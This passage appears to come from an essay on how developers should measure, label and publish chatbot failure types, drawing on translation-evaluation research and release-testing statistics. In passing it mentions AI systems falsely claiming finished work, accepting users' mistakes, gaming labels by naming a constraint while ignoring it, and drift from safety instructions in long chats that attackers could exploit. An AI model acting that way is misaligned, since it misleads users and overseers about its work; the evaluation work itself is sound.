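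The labels probably explain little of this change. When other professional translators scored each segment from 0 to 6, they produced nearly the same ranking as the labels, so the raters' expertise seems to have mattered more. The labels did add a profile of each system's errors. Among the seven machine systems for English to German, eTranslation had the lowest penalty for fluency errors but only the fourth lowest for accuracy errors.

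Translation researchers have since moved away from error types for ranking. In *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark errors as major or minor, without a category, and then give an overall score. ESA ordered 74 of 78 pairs of systems the same way as WMT's MQM labels, and a fresh round of MQM also matched on 74. ESA was also 32% faster and didn't need annotators with MQM training. WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025, and WMT (2026) tests automatic metrics against a newer version of it. But *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) brings error categories back, with finer grades of severity.

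One of Freitag and colleagues' main findings, that professionals still clearly preferred human translations, also no longer holds. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the human translation came first for five of six language pairs in WMT's MQM data from 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three in 2024.

A developer that only wants to know which of two models is better therefore doesn't need failure types. Types are useful for deciding what to fix, or whether a model suits a particular job.

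### Sampling ordinary and long conversations

A developer needs a random sample of conversations to estimate how often users encounter a failure. Random samples contain few long conversations, so the developer also needs a separate sample of those. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used a sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and about 67% had at most two user messages.

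The developer should report failure rates for long and short conversations separately, or weight each group by its share of real use. Suppose 4% of conversations are long, and failures occur in 20% of long conversations and 2% of short ones. The overall rate is 0.04 × 20% + 0.96 × 2%, or about 2.7%. Pooling equal numbers of each without weights would give 11%.

An unreleased model has no real conversations to sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI instead takes real ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, adds them to its list, fixes the grading instructions, and predicts how often each kind will occur. After release, it repeats the measurement on real conversations.

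Across several GPT-5 releases, the method correctly predicted whether the real rate of a type of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 84% of cases, counting only types whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the types that OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts also cover, it was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for those tests.

This is the closest existing template for a failure report, but it leaves out some dialogue failures. Sheahan and Carroll's list of failure types for the project includes hate, fabricated facts and false claims of finished work, but not contradictions, forgotten constraints or sycophancy. The method also grades a single new reply to a conversation with an older model, so it doesn't measure how the new model's own mistakes accumulate. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but that may not hold for failures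 that depend on the model's earlier replies. A developer would need simulated users or conversations with volunteers to measure those failures.

Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll's predictions from WildChat were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates for recent models, but were much worse for failures involving tools and long tasks.

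### Defining the types

Each type of failure needs a definition, an example and a rule for distinguishing it from similar types. In the Edinburgh conversation, the assistant praised the user's budgeting after she had added up her hotel bill wrongly. One possible rule is that a false statement counts as "accepts the user's mistake" if the user made it first, and as "factual error" if the assistant did. The list also needs an "other" type, so that annotators don't have to force new problems into existing types.

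Categories will still overlap, so annotators can give a reply several labels, as long as the developer also publishes the share of replies with any failure. If 4% of replies ignore a constraint, 3% contain a contradiction and 6% have at least one of these problems, readers can work out that 1% have both. But annotators can still use the categories differently, even with rules and multiple labels. In Freitag and colleagues' study, one of six trained translators used the "awkward style" category more than usual, while another hardly used it. The developer could merge types that annotators can't separate, though this would make the profile less informative.

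Lists of failure types also go out of date. Kim and colleagues examined nine sets of MQM labels from 2022 to 2024 and found that only three had a category for errors in names, so nobody can use the labels to track these errors from year to year. A developer can reduce this problem by numbering each version of the list, keeping a core of unchanged definitions, and relabelling some of the previous model's replies whenever it adds a type. Even then, the list will lack failures that nobody has seen yet.

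### Labelling and agreement

At least two people should independently label part of the sample, and the developer should publish their agreement for each type of failure, because an overall figure could hide poor agreement on rare types. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared rounds of human MQM labels for the same translations. The F1 between rounds was 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.08 for inconsistency and 0.02 for "other". Agreement may be higher for dialogue labels, because answering a yes-or-no question about a reply is easier than marking the same passages in a long text.

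Failure rates also depend on who does the labelling. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated WMT's MQM labelling with different professionals, the new annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 for WMT's. Yet both groups ranked the systems in nearly the same order. If one company reports a failure rate of 2% and another reports 8%, the difference could come from stricter annotators at the second company. A developer comparing its own models can avoid this problem by having the same people label all of them. It should also correct the rates for known labelling errors.

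The obvious objection is cost. At the median speed of ABC-Eval's annotators with the smaller set of labels, two people would need about 1,000 hours in total to label 2,000 conversations. There are ways to reduce this:

- *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that translators needed 2–12% less time when they revised automatic labels instead of starting from nothing. To check whether they trusted earlier labels too much, the researchers planted false ones, a precaution that developers could copy.
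- Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI assistance cut the annotation budget by 24%, by skipping segments that seemed free of errors. In dialogue, that could mean skipping the failures that are hardest to notice.

Almaghout and colleagues found that four language models nearly matched people on mistranslation but scored zero or close to it on many rare categories. The most practical arrangement is probably for a model to label everything and for people to check a random sample. But the developer would still have very few human labels for rare failures, where it needs them most.

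### Grading severity

A simple severity scale could have three grades. A minor failure causes the user little trouble, a major one gives the user a wrong or unusable answer, and a critical one could cause serious harm if the user acted on it. Suggesting peanut sauce for a guest with a peanut allergy would be critical.

Freitag and colleagues left out a "critical" severity grade because what counts as critical depends on the context, which they thought would make annotators disagree. Chatbot failures have the same problem. How serious it is to recommend a restaurant with stairs depends on whether the user can climb them, and annotators can judge that only if the conversation mentions it.

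The developer should publish the number of failures at each grade instead of relying on a weighted total. Suppose one model makes ten minor errors and one major error, and another makes three major errors. MQM counts one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so both models have a penalty of 15. If a major error counted for ten points, the penalties would be 20 and 30. Freitag and colleagues chose the five-point weight because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. They did not measure whether a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

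### Rates per turn and per conversation

The developer should report each failure rate per turn, counting only the assistant's turns, and per conversation. If a failure occurs independently in a share *p* of replies, the share of conversations with *k* replies that contain at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A failure that occurs in 0.5% of replies affects 14% of conversations with 30 replies (1 − 0.995³⁰) but only 1% of conversations with two.

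Several failures often occur in the same conversation, so readers can't reliably calculate the share of conversations with a failure from the share of replies that fail, or the reverse. In 1,000 conversations with 30 replies each, if 0.5% of replies fail, there are 150 failures. If each affected conversation contains three failures, 50 conversations (5%) are affected, but if each contains only one, 150 (15%) are.

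This clustering also makes the rate per turn less certain. If the 30,000 replies were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.08 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that accounting for related test questions can more than triple the standard error. If it tripled here, the margin would be about 0.24 points, and the interval would run from about 0.26% to 0.74%.

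For rare failures, the usual formula for a confidence interval breaks down. Suppose 2 of 1,000 conversations contain a failure. The usual formula gives an interval from −0.08% to 0.48%, although a negative rate is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

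where *p* is now the observed rate, *n* is the number of conversations and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the same data, it gives 0.05% to 0.73%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) prefers a slightly more cautious method, Agresti–Coull, but also finds the Wilson interval reasonable.

If the sample contains no failures, the true rate may still be above zero. The chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true rate. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the true rate could still be about 0.3% if a sample of 1,000 conversations contains no failures. At that rate, an assistant that holds 10 million conversations a day would fail in about 30,000 of them.

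Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use, under regulatory requirements, for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to dialogue. If annotators notice only half of all contradictions and find none in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

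### Comparing with the previous model

The new and old models should answer the same user messages, because some messages are harder than others. Suppose each model replies to the same 2,000 conversations. The old model fails in 50 and the new one in 34, with both failing in 26. The failure rate drops by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 1.35. If the same failure counts came from two separate samples of 2,000, the interval would run from about −0.1 to 1.7, so the developer couldn't be confident that the new model was better.

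Annotators can also read the replies side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this with English-to-Japanese translations in *Contrastive ESA*. Showing three translations at once instead of one reduced the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores from 20 to 17 points out of 100. A stronger translation on the same screen had a small but consistent effect on the others' scores. Long conversations would be harder to compare this way because they diverge after the first reply.

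### Two releases with the same average

Suppose a developer tests two candidate releases on 2,000 conversations each, and both get an average rating of 4.7 out of 5. The table uses invented figures to show the share of conversations with each type of failure. No conversation has more than one type.

| Failure | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores a stated constraint | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Accepts the user's mistake | 1.0% | 5.0% |
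| Contradicts itself | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Makes a factual error | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Other | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Any failure | 11.0% | 11.0% |

A travel company has good reason to choose B, since its customers mention wheelchairs, budgets and allergies and expect the assistant to remember them. A school looking for a homework tutor should prefer A, because B is five times as likely to accept a pupil's wrong answer. Neither should consider the difference in factual errors, which could easily be due to chance.

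The failure profile also affects what people do after choosing a model. A company that uses A could have its software repeat the customer's requirements before every reply, but this wouldn't help with B's main weakness, accepting users' mistakes. B's developer would want to check whether its training rewards agreeing with users. If the previous model accepted users' mistakes in only 1% of conversations, the developer might also delay B, even though its average rating doesn't show a problem.

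The severity of the failures could change these decisions. If nearly all the constraints A ignored concerned reply length, and those B ignored concerned allergies, the travel company might be better off with A.

### Training on the labels

Failure labels can also help developers choose and check training data. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, Li, Zhang and Ye (2026) used a program to select 10,000 conversations from a much larger collection to train small language models. The program favored varied requests, replies that stayed on the subject while adding something new, and answers in the form the question called for. Models trained on these conversations had the best average rank in the paper's tests.

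Li and colleagues used error labels to find out what their program for choosing conversations had changed. GPT-4o assigned a main error type or "no error" to conversations that only their program or only a rival method had chosen. On average across four rivals, the share of error-free conversations was 6.9 percentage points higher for their program. Topic drift was 3.4 points less common and unsupported content 2.5 points less common, but contradictions hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the program's tendency to choose longer, richer conversations left more room for inconsistency. A developer who saw only the better test scores wouldn't know that contradictions still needed work.

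Error labels can also be used more directly in training. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) trains translation models on MQM labels, which mark the parts of a translation that are wrong.

Developers may then train their models to do well on the published list without making them better. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that use similar scores to choose among possible translations. *In the Blind* (2026) shows that a metric can differ widely from human judgement, whatever the cause. The metric MetricX rated TranslateGemma best of seven model families, but human evaluators gave its translations an average of 54.1 out of 100, compared with 79.0 for GPT-5.5's and 80.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

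Developers can publish the definitions but keep the test conversations private, use new conversations for every release, and have people check the labels. If a model then ignores fewer constraints in conversations it has never seen, training on the listed failures has helped. But a model could also learn to mention a constraint and still ignore it, for example by writing "since your father uses a wheelchair" before recommending a cellar, and a careless labeller might miss this. Work on listed failures may also leave less time for unlisted ones.

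### Publishing examples

Each failure type should come with a few complete examples, including borderline cases and the reasons for their labels, so that readers can judge how strict the annotators were. Random examples are better than chosen ones because a developer choosing them could pick the mildest. Developers should publish real users' conversations only with the users' consent or after careful rewriting.

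Published weaknesses can help people misuse a model. If a developer reports that a model often stops following its initial instructions after 40 exchanges, someone trying to get around a safety rule knows to keep talking. The developer could withhold the details of failures that involve safety rules, or publish them only after fixing the problem. Most other types of failure put the user at risk, so the user benefits from a warning. The two kinds can be hard to separate, because a model may forget a dinner guest's allergy for the same reason it forgets a safety instruction. Secrecy also gives limited protection, because attackers can find the weakness by experimenting.

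### Failures that fit no type

A small "other" category doesn't prove that the list of error types is complete. In Freitag and colleagues' study, it held only 0.5% of the errors in German and 0.1% of those in English, but annotators working from a list may choose the nearest listed type or overlook errors that aren't on it.

A better check is to give new conversations to people who haven't seen the list of failure types, ask them to describe any problems in their own words, and have someone else try to match their descriptions to the types. If 60 of 200 failures match no type, the list misses about 30% of failures, with a 95% interval of 24% to 37%. A similar audit for Hy-MultiTurn found that more than half of the problems fell outside its six mechanisms.

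The developer should repeat the audit after release, when people start using the model in new ways. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes finding failures from how users respond. This can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but it will miss those that users don't notice or mention. The developer therefore also needs to examine conversations without complaints.

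Checking the published rates after release also matters, because a failure the developer already tracks can still occur at an unexpected rate. Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its search tool superficially as a calculator. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.
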